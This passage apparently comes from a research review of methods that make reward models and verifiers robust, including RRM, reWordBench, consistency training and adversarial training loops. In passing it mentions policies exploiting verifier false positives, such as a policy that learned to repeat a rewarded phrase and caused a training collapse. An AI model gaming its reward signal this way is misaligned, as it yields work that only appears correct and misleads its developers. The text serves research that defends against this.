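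The other methods have some evidence from trained policies, mainly on general conversation. Liu and colleagues used RRM to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, then trained a policy on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval-2, a chat benchmark, was 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the standard reward model, and its responses were 29% shorter. reWordBench fine-tuned a policy on the highest-scoring of 64 responses, and a language model judge likewise preferred the results of consistency training.

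Both procedures select their training responses once, from the starting model's output, so the policy cannot discover a rewarded phrase, produce it more often and build on it, as Zhao and colleagues' policy did. CompassVerifier's developers, however, used their checker as a reward in reinforcement learning and report that it gave more precise feedback than alternatives. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports better RLHF results from reward models trained on adversarial examples, which are texts found by searching for ones that mislead the models.

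Adversarial training could cover cues that no one has listed. A developer could train a policy against the verifier, have an independent grader find the responses that the verifier wrongly rewarded, add them to the training set as negatives, and repeat. Lightman and colleagues did something similar when they sent convincing wrong solutions to human labellers between rounds of training. A developer could also measure what augmentation contributes by training the same policy once against Multi-sub RM and once against Master-RM-7B, on the questions that produced the original collapse. The two verifiers' average false positive rates differ by only a point, so a large difference between the runs would show that Multi-sub RM's few remaining false positives were enough to mislead a policy.
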